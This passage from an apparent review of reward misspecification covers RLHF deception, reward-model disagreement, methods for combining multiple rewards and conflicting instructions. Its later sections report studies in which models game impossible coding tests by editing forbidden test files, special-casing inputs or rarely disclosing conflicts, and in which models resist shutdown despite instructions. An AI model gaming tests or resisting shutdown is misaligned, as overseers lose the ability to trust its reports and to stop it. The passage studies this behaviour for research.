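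In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A suspicious evaluator may think that the assistant did nothing, so the assistant learns to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the behaviour in the first example deceptive inflation, because it makes people overestimate the result, and the behaviour in the second overjustification, because the assistant sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if any given state always looks the same to the evaluator, a policy that seems best to the evaluator but is not truly optimal must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly optimal policy that does not seem best to the evaluator.

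The reward described so far is misspecified. It becomes ambiguous when developers try to correct it by modelling what the evaluator sees and believes. Suppose a log shows success, and the evaluator thinks it equally likely that error messages were on or off. If the ratings imply an average value of 5, success might be worth 5 in both cases, or 0 with messages on and 10 with messages off. Both versions always produce the same ratings, but under the second the best policy is to turn messages off.

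Lang and colleagues describe exactly which total rewards fit the feedback. Let G be the true total for each possible course of events. Another total G̃ fits equally well if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation. G′ must also be a total that some reward function could produce. In the example, G′ is −5 for success with messages on and +5 for success with messages off. Potential shaping normally adds only the constant c to the totals, so it leaves the best policy alone, but G′ can change it. In the long-log example, no G′ except zero meets both conditions, and the feedback determines the totals up to a constant.

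Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases, two for each example. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, but RLHF with a correct model of the evaluator found it in three cases. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity led the assistant to keep hiding errors. One of the three successes was also ambiguous according to the theory, and they attribute that success to luck. The simulations had only a handful of states and gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs. Real evaluators' beliefs are hard to know, although they prove that small errors in modelling these beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals when no ambiguity remains.

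### Reward models that agree until they are used

With real data, a reward model also has to score answers unlike any that people have compared. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the data determines those scores. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each version, again with different seeds. They did this at three model sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, for three tasks: summarising online posts, answering helpfully and keeping news summaries consistent with their sources.

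On new data of the same kind they were trained on, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. The largest ones chose the better of two post summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they made different choices more than half the time, at every size and in both summarising posts and answering helpfully. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. The human comparisons were the same throughout, so the pretraining seed partly determined which answers counted as good. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues had already observed in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, an earlier version of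 this work, that picking the highest-scoring answer promotes answers on which reward models are likely to disagree.

Combining several reward models is an obvious remedy, but an ambiguity that is harmless in a single model can then cause problems. Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question, which determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for one question changes nothing. If three models differ by such constants, however, the lowest score may always come from the same model, and the other two then have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

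Groups of five reward models worked better than single ones, and groups whose models came from different pretraining runs worked better than groups from the same run. But no group could correct errors that all five of its models shared. Models trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats.

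## Several rewards combined into one

Developers combine several reward models' estimates of the same quality, and they also combine rewards for different qualities. For example, a language model trained on mathematics problems may receive one reward for a correct answer, another for a short answer and a third for the requested format. These rewards can conflict even if each one measures its quality perfectly.

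Training needs a single number to maximise, so developers use scalarisation, which turns a list of rewards into one score. The usual form is a weighted sum:

s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The weights determine how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another. With weights of 2 and 1, one extra point of the first reward makes up for losing two points of the second.

### The compromise that no weighting selects

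Suppose the delivery robot has three possible policies. The fast one scores 1 for speed and 0 for quiet, the quiet one scores 0 and 1, and the moderate one scores 0.4 on both. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and here it contains all three.

If speed has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, the fast policy scores w, the quiet one 1 − w, and the moderate one 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the moderate policy. Equal weights tie the two extremes, and raising w to 0.51 makes the fast policy score highest, which is another of the jumps that occur at ties. A designer who chose equal weights to get a balance would end up with one of the extremes. If the moderate policy scored 0.6 on both speed and quiet, it would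 score highest at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The outcome therefore depends on which policies are possible, which the designer may not know before training.

Losing the moderate policy may not matter. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip and goes either fast or quietly averages 0.5 on both rewards, which beats the moderate policy's 0.4. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish cases where the average outcome matters from cases where each single outcome does. A logistics company might care about its average delivery time and fuel use, but a patient cares about the benefits and side effects of their own treatment.

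The distinction also affects non-linear scalarisation, such as measuring success by the worse of the two scores. If the designer averages each score over all trips and then takes the worse average, the coin-tossing robot scores 0.5 and beats the moderate one. If the designer takes the worse score on each trip and then averages, the coin-tossing robot scores 0, because every trip fails completely on one count, and the moderate robot wins with 0.4. An instruction to balance speed and quiet is compatible with either calculation.

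### Weights that nobody wrote down

Changing the unit of a reward changes how much it counts in the total. If the designer measures quiet from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 and keeps the same weights, quiet counts 100 times as much as before.

In GRPO, a reward's influence also depends on how much it varies among answers to the same question, because the method compares those answers with one another. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that for uncorrelated rewards and very large groups of answers, the correlation between a reward and the training signal is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two such rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are about 0.2 and 0.98.

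Researchers trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. After GRPO, the Llama model's readability score had risen from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy had fallen from 0.65 to 0.60. One output was a simplified English sentence with no Japanese in it, which scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward before adding them, this rose to 68.8%, and neither score fell. The other two models beat their untrained versions even with ordinary GRPO. *Two is better than one* (2026) also finds that the reward with the higher variance dominates when developers add rewards before normalising.

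Correlations between rewards act as another hidden weight. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools and gave rewards for format, length and structure only when accuracy was positive. These rewards therefore tended to rise and fall together, and a weighted sum counted their shared variation several times.

Whether this needs correcting depends on what the designer means by a weight. A weight of 0.3 on length could mean that each point of the length reward adds 0.3 to the score, in which case the sum is already right. It could also mean that 0.3 applies only to the part of the length reward that is uncorrelated with accuracy. Olaleye and colleagues take the second reading and remove the correlations between rewards before adding them, a step called whitening.

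Whitening can give a reward a negative weight, so that training pushes it down. With two rewards of weights a and b, where a is larger, this happens to the lighter one if their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment where accuracy and format had a correlation of about 0.98, training lowered the format reward from 0.67 to 0.13. The full method combines whitening with normalisation over the whole training batch. In tool calling with three or four rewards, it earned almost 4% more reward in training than a method that normalises each reward among the answers to a single question and doesn't whiten, but its accuracy on new questions was slightly lower. Olaleye and colleagues did not test the two changes separately in these settings, so the gain can't be credited to whitening alone.

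### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that GRPO's normalisation can also reward an answer no more for meeting two criteria than for meeting one. Suppose a model samples two answers to a question, and an answer earns 1 point for each of two criteria it meets. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707 (dividing by n − 1), so the better answer's advantage is 0.5/0.707, or 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414, so the better answer's advantage is 1/1.414, again 0.707.

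Their remedy, group reward-decoupled normalisation (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group, takes the weighted sum, and then normalises the result across the whole training batch. Before that last step, the signals are:

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

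Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to call tools, with rewards for correctness and format, and averaged the results over five runs. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO on accuracy and 0.6 points higher on format. A model trained using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation never learned the format.

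On mathematics problems, models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. On the AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of answers over the token limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. GDPO kept answers within the limit more often in every comparison, but GRPO was slightly more accurate in several, including the MATH benchmark with DeepSeek-R1-7B.

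How much of this corrects an error is debatable. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding rewards before normalising discards information about trade-offs, because answers with the same total receive the same signal. But a designer who wants to maximise the total should treat such answers alike. GRPO's normalisation also still ranks the answer with the higher total above the other when two answers are to the same question, and changes only how strongly that question affects the model.

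Separate normalisation can change which answer is favoured. Suppose one answer is correct and scores 0.90 for brevity, while another is wrong and scores 0.91. Their totals are 1.90 and 0.91, so GRPO favours the correct answer. GDPO normalises each reward separately, which makes both differences the same size. The correct answer gets +0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for brevity, and the wrong one gets the reverse. With equal weights, the 0.01 difference in brevity cancels out the difference in correctness, and both answers end up at zero. A continuous length reward can produce differences this small, though the yes-or-no reward in Liu and colleagues' experiments can't.

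Other results with GDPO are mixed. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained programming models of four sizes with seven rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. Their method keeps the weighted total and changes only the divisor, so that one reward with a large scale can't dominate it. This method had the best average at every size. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, reports that four GDPO variants failed to beat a simpler baseline and attributes this to normalisation diluting the correctness signal. One of the variants ran out of memory and another was unstable, so this is weak evidence against GDPO itself.

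### When one objective rises and another falls

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study training in which some objectives improve while others get worse, which they call cross-objective interference. They compare nine ways of combining objectives, from fixed weights to methods that adjust the weights or combine separate updates, and add one of their own.

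The main test used rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems. Across ten methods and three small models, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19. Eighteen of these runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used Qwen3-1.7B with a fixed weighted sum. The starting model therefore mattered at least as much as the method.

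With fixed reward weights, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose to about 50% and then fell to 36%, still well above its starting point. When rewarded for accuracy alone, the model finished at 53.5%, after a much smaller fall from its peak. Most of the decline therefore came from combining the objectives, not from unstable training.

Other tasks had larger trade-offs. In programming, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19. In summarisation, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their faithfulness to the source rose, because such short summaries have little room for false statements, but their coverage of it fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

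Lu and Jiang explain interference with a covariance law. For a small training step of size η that maximises the combined score s while staying close to the current model, the change in objective m is approximately

Δrₘ ≈ η · Cov(rₘ, s)

where the covariance is taken over the model's own answers to a question and averaged over questions. An objective improves if answers that do well on it also tend to have high combined scores.

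Suppose a model gives a long, correct answer half the time and a short, clear, wrong one the other half. The long answer earns 1 point for accuracy only, and the short one earns 1 point each for conciseness and clarity. If each reward has a weight of one third, the long answer scores 0.33 and the short one 0.67. The covariance of accuracy with the score is then 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (0.33 − 0.67), or about −0.08, so training lowers accuracy. If accuracy instead has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the long answer scores 0.6 and the short one 0.4. The covariance is then +0.05, so training raises accuracy.

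The law fits the instruction-following experiment, where helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of questions and fell slightly while obedience to constraints improved. It doesn't explain the largest declines, which came in mathematics and summarisation. The covariance there was negative on fewer than 2% of questions, yet accuracy fell from its peak and coverage collapsed. Lu and Jiang point out that the law describes a single step and can't predict where training ends. They suggest that training may also stall near solutions that favour the easy objectives, especially when the model rarely produces the best answer. This could account for the differences between models, but their analysis gives only sufficient conditions for the combined score to converge, and an individual objective can fall even when the combined score converges.

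Their own method raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance drops below a target. With the highest target for accuracy, final accuracy on mathematics rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. By then, accuracy made up 74% of the total weight. The method didn't prevent the collapse in summarisation. The designer also has to choose the covariance targets, and their effect on behaviour is harder to predict than that of ordinary weights.

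### Separate gradients

A reward's gradient is the direction in which to adjust a model's parameters to increase that reward. Adding rewards together also adds their gradients, which hides any conflict between them. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a separate gradient for each reward. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which means that a step along one reduces the other's reward.

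The method divides rewards into task rewards, such as running forwards, and regularisers, such as penalties for high motor torque. If a regulariser's gradient conflicts with a task gradient, the method removes the part that opposes the task gradient. For example, suppose the task gradient is (2, 0) and the torque gradient is (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (1, 1), so the penalty halves progress on the task. Removing the conflicting part changes the torque gradient to (0, 1), and the sum becomes (2, 1). Task rewards are not ranked against each other, so when two of them conflict, the method adjusts both gradients.

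On 13 simulated robot tasks, this did better than ordinary training on 10, by an average of 4.6%. The gain was statistically significant on four tasks, and one task got significantly worse. Tasks with more conflicts tended to benefit more. The ranking mattered on two further tasks with added style goals. With the ranking, humanoid running improved by about 80%, compared with 30% when all rewards had equal priority. Throwing improved by 2.6% with the ranking but worsened by 65% with equal priority.

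The designer must decide which rewards belong to the task, and their scale still matters. Munn and colleagues avoid normalising each reward separately because that would erase the differences in scale. They also don't guarantee that the final policy lies on the Pareto front. Separating gradients isn't sufficient in language models either. Lu and Jiang tested four methods that do this, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B one fell 42 percentage points from its peak accuracy, the largest drop of any method in the study. They also observed interference between objectives whose gradients did not strongly conflict.

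### Mixing policies

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train a separate policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns to produce answers that fail on at least one of them. All these policies share one language model and differ in a learned prefix added to the input. To generate text, the system combines their probabilities for each possible next token. For two rewards, the underlying formula for a whole answer y is

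π(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ · π₂(y)^α₂ / π₋(y)^γ

where π₁ and π₂ are the policies for the two rewards, π₋ is the negative policy, and α₁ + α₂ − γ = 1. A developer can change the coefficients after training, without training again.

Without the negative policy, this formula gives the same optimum as a weighted sum of the rewards with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for its fast, quiet and moderate policies, and each reward policy multiplies the probability of a choice by e^(10r), where r is the reward for that choice. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.5, the mixture picks the fast and quiet policies 42% of the time each and the moderate policy 16% of the time.

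The negative policy can change this result. Suppose it multiplies the probability of each choice by e^(10f), where the failure score f is 1 minus the worse of the two rewards. The extremes have a failure score of 1, and the moderate policy has a score of 0.6. With all three coefficients at 1, the mixture picks the moderate policy 79% of the time. The result improves because this definition of failure penalises doing badly on any single reward. Someone has to choose that definition as well as the coefficients.

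Liang and colleagues trained models with rewards for correctness and format, then measured how many answers to difficult science questions met both criteria. With their method, 28.4% of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's answers did, compared with 9.6% for the best method that combined the rewards. Most of that gain came from better formatting, since accuracy was only about 2 points higher. The method's leads on two Qwen2.5 models were 4.2 and 1.1 points. The paper reports an overall lead of 8.0 points for the smaller Qwen2.5 model, but this appears to include an arithmetic error, because averaging that model's scores in the same way as the others gives about 2.6 points.

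### Limits and rankings

A designer can also avoid exchange rates by setting a limit or a ranking. "Go as fast as possible with a quiet score of at least 0.4" selects the moderate policy if the limit applies to every trip. If the limit applies to the average, a robot can go at full speed on 60% of trips and as quietly as possible on the rest. Its average speed is then 0.6, which is higher than the moderate policy's 0.4. The designer therefore has to choose both the limit and what it applies to, and a limit chosen before training may be impossible for any policy to meet.

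Developers often enforce limits with a Lagrangian method, which raises a reward's weight while the system violates that reward's limit and lowers the weight otherwise. When Lu and Jiang tested this approach on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it ended with slightly higher accuracy than their own method (44% against 42%), but its answers were three to four times as long.

Under a strict ranking, the program compares policies on the most important reward first and uses the next only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues note that a single score may not be able to represent this ordering, in which case the program must compare the lists of rewards directly. If speed ranks first, the robot takes the fast policy, and even a tiny gain in speed would outweigh any amount of noise. Strict rankings therefore work best when the top criterion is coarse, such as whether an answer is right or wrong.

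Liu and colleagues used a ranking of this kind because changing the reward weights had little effect. Short answers were much easier to learn than correct ones, so both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

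They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With the original rewards and equal weights, a short wrong answer earned 1 point, the same as a long correct one. Under the new rule, the short wrong answer earned nothing. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight now made overlong answers steadily more common, as a designer would expect.

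*What Broke & Why* also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness. The designer still has to decide which reward comes first and what threshold it must meet before the others count. In Liu and colleagues' programming experiment, a program had to pass every test to earn the length reward, so a short program that passed nine tests out of ten received no reward for its length.

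## Written instructions that conflict or leave priorities open

Liu and colleagues built their ranking of correctness above brevity into the reward formula, so the program applied it the same way to every answer. But people instruct a trained language model in words, and they often don't specify which instruction matters more. Suppose the delivery robot runs on a language model and has two notes, "deliver every parcel today" and "stay out of the left corridor during meetings". The right corridor is blocked, and today's meeting lasts until midnight. The notes don't settle whether the robot should deliver the last parcel. What it does depends on habits from training, the wording of the notes and whatever else is in its input.

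### Tests that contradict the task

Programming is a convenient place to study such conflicts, because running the code shows which instruction a model followed. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the automatic tests of existing coding tasks so that no correct program could pass them. They used 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, where the model writes a single function, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, where it fixes a fault in a real software project with many files. Claude Sonnet 4 produced two altered versions of each task:

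- In the one-off version, one test expects a wrong result. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, the altered test expects 5.
- In the conflicting version, the original test stays and a second test contradicts it, so the same call has to return both 4 and 5.

A pass means something slightly different in each version, because a reader of a one-off task could conclude that the test is up to date and the description is not. In a conflicting task, the tests also contradict each other, which rules out that explanation.

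The researchers checked the altered SWE-bench tasks by running them against the known correct solution and against unchanged code, and dropped any that either could pass. Models could read and edit the test files and submit several times, with a report of failed tests after each attempt. The main prompt told them to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with it, and not to modify the tests. Zhong and colleagues call the share of impossible tasks that a model passes its cheating rate. GPT-5's rates varied widely:

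| Tasks | Conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict prompt | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict prompt | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser prompt | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict prompt and an option to stop | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict prompt | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Two loosest prompts | Over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict prompt | 1% |

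Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models cheated more often on the altered versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the cheating.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the prompt had forbidden. GPT-5 and o3 also used methods that left the test file unchanged. Some of their code recognised the test and returned the expected value, and some counted how often the test had called a function and returned a different result the second time. In one case, GPT-5 wrapped a value in an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

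The loosest prompt told models to implement the function according to the specification and to pass all tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. The next prompt dropped the demand to pass the tests, yet GPT-5 and o3 still passed them on more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The models evidently treated passing tests as part of the job even when the prompt didn't mention it, though the reports of failed tests may have encouraged this. The strictest prompt, which told models what to do about a flawed test, lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 but only to 33% for o3.

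Permission to stop had a large effect on some models in the SWE-bench tasks. In the main set-up, models had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received another report of failed tests after each failed submission. In a variant, a model could submit a set phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run at once, which is a rudimentary way to ask for clarification. GPT-5's rate on conflicting tasks then fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

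Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also made models worse at the original tasks. Making the test files read-only preserved legitimate performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but didn't stop them from cheating in other ways.

Some of the SWE-bench rates are uncertain because some altered test files were broken (for example, they didn't compile). *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. A model that repairs such a file to run it isn't necessarily favouring a wrong test.

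### Newer models

Models released in 2026 differ greatly. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task description. In one task, the function had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti instructed the agent to implement the function according to the specification and leave the test file alone, and told it that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

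Five models each attempted every task at three levels of pressure, both with and without a note about a human auditor. Ozer and Nti counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the test file or if its program passed the contradictory test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Neither pressure nor the auditor note had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing. Two models added later, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3, also cheated in most episodes.

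Ozer and Nti then added one sentence giving the specification priority over any test that contradicted it. With that change, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 episodes. Because each model ran only 40 episodes, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 7%, but the drop from 86% is far too large to be chance.

"Cheating" is a debatable word for some of the original episodes. A program that treats the Panama sentence as a special case meets the stated condition for acceptance and leaves the test file alone, so it breaks only one of three instructions. But the models that cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time and clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. Even if the priority was unclear, they could have mentioned the problem in their final report without breaking any instruction.

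*The Memory Trap* (2026) found that, on ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.8 modified the tests in 21% of SWE-bench sessions without memory and in 68% when it had a memory of earlier interactions. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 11% and 14%. These rates cover only one method of cheating, so they aren't directly comparable with the totals for 2025 models. But they show that material unrelated to either instruction can change how a model resolves the same conflict.

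Related results suggest that developers can change such behaviour from one version to the next. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined SWE-bench Pro tasks that models appeared to have passed. GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the rules on 68% of them and GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. Claude Fable 5 had broken them on 73% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 11%. These figures cover rule-breaking in general, not just the choice between a description and a test that contradicts it.

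### The dispute over shutdown instructions

A similar question arises when a model's task conflicts with an instruction to let itself be shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), from Palisade Research, tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer later problems.

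Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about shutdown. This is unsurprising, since their only instruction was to complete the task. An explicit instruction in the user's prompt to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3. Grok 4 behaved differently:

| Instruction | Grok 4's resistance |
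|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 72% |
| Allow shutdown even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow shutdown, with priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% |

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt. Placing it there would be expected to strengthen it, because the system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which normally rank above a user's. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to.

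Google DeepMind's interpretability team offered a simpler explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. The team recreated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it in advance to comply with any shutdown message. The model ran the command straight away in 84% of 1,000 episodes. In many of the others, it reasoned about how to finish the maths or save its progress first. When the team specified that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others, and that the model should comply by continuing to run the command, compliance rose to 100%. The same wording removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini, even when the models learned that a newer model would replace them.

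Palisade replied that clear priority had not removed the behaviour in every model it tested, as Grok 4's figures show. The two groups' views still overlap, since Palisade also attributes the resistance mainly to a tendency to complete tasks, and neither group claims to have found a general drive to survive. In a further DeepMind experiment, the shutdown message arrived only after the maths was finished, and all three models complied every time. This is evidence against a survival drive, but it doesn't show whether the earlier resistance came from ambiguous instructions or a strong tendency to finish tasks, because neither would cause resistance once the task is done.

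If the behaviour persists after the instruction is made unequivocal, ambiguity doesn't explain it. Grok 4 still resisted shutdown in 67% of trials when told to allow it even at the expense of its task. That instruction gives shutdown priority over the maths task, so something other than ambiguity must explain most of those trials.

A drop in resistance under a more forceful instruction is weak evidence that the model had been unsure of the priority. Resistance would also drop if the model had a strong tendency to finish tasks and only forceful wording could override it. Grok 4's drop from 67% to 2% fits this second explanation, because the last instruction added emphasis to a priority that was already clear. A better test would compare instructions that are equally clear but differ in emphasis.

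An instruction can also be clear about what comes first but not about how to comply. The DeepMind wording clarified both, so its success can't be credited to priority alone. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well when the DeepMind team tried them in its own version of the experiment. ImpossibleBench has a similar complication. GPT-5 cheated at a rate of 54% under a prompt that told it to stop, but the set-up required it to keep going, so ambiguity may explain much of that cheating. With a real way to stop, the rate fell to 9%, which is better evidence of a tendency to pass tests whatever the instructions.

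Thorstad doubts that the shutdown results support broad conclusions about dangerous AI, because they come from one harmless task and Grok 4 accounts for most of the resistance that remains when instructions are clear. The point about Grok 4 relies on results with the instruction in the user prompt, where models were more obedient than when the same instruction was in the system prompt.

### Who decides when principles conflict

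Developers also use written principles earlier, when they collect the judgements that a model learns from. Annotators, who may be humans or other models, apply the principles to choose the better of two answers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare the annotators' freedom in making this choice to a judge's discretion. In one of their examples, a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating asks for health advice. An annotator who puts accuracy first, one who wants to refer people to doctors and one who wants to reduce anxiety may disagree about which answer is better, although all three accept the same principles.

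To measure this discretion, Buyl and colleagues ask which of two answers each principle favours. A principle may also favour neither. There are three possible cases:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

One study applied 21 principles from a public consultation to two collections of human safety judgements, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and used GPT-4o to decide which answer each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of answer pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference. Adding principles can reduce indifference but is also likely to create more conflicts.

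When there is consensus, an annotator who picks the other answer is acting arbitrarily by this measure. The rates were:

| Annotator | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward models | 21.0–22.9% | 13.1–18.3% |
| Llama-3 8B, before and after RLHF | 66.1%, 67.3% | 48.2%, 50.3% |
| Mistral-7B, before and after RLHF | 8.0%, 9.1% | 58.7%, 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
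| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |

The human figures may overstate how arbitrary the annotators' choices were. Neither collection comes with a complete list of the principles behind it, and the 21 principles come from a separate project. An annotator who departs from the consensus of those principles could be following a sensible principle that isn't on the list. GPT-4o's very low rates are even harder to interpret, because the consensus was also based on GPT-4o's output.

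When principles conflict, their priority can be measured by how often an annotator sides with one over another. If an annotator sides with helpfulness over caution in 73% of the conflicts between them, helpfulness has the higher priority in practice, whatever the written list implies. Buyl and colleagues summarise these results by giving each principle a weight, much like a chess rating. The difference between two weights determines how often the annotator is likely to side with each principle, using the same formula as the Boltzmann model with β = 1, so 73% corresponds to a difference of about 1. Comparing a model's ranking of principles with people's shows whether it has learned their priorities. Reward models trained on human choices could match people's priorities closely. Language models then trained with those reward models did not reliably match them, and ready-made models such as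 GPT-4o also differed substantially from people. Part of the gap may come from the method, since Buyl and colleagues asked the language models to judge pairs of answers, whereas RLHF trains them to write answers.

The procedure for applying written principles can also set priorities that nobody chose. In constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a model judges answers against a list of principles. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that the model draws one principle at random for each judgement. Suppose two principles about safety favour one answer and one about helpfulness favours the other. If the model follows whichever of the three it draws, it prefers the safe answer two thirds of the time. If the helpfulness principle were divided into two similar ones, the model would prefer each answer half the time. The number of principles on a subject therefore affects how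 much weight the subject gets, even if the extra principles were only meant to explain a view more fully.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that this kind of judgement is unavoidable, because principles such as avoiding harm and respecting free speech don't specify how to weigh them against each other in borderline cases. Writing down a full ranking may have little effect on a model that is already trained. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and ranked the values for each model. They then put each model's ranking in its system prompt and tested it on dilemmas with two possible actions. The ranking did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their stated values, and the Claude models' choices moved further away.

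A ranking of 16 values leaves the model to work out which values a situation involves and how strongly. The single sentence that removed cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment instead specified the exact conflict the model was about to face and how to resolve it.

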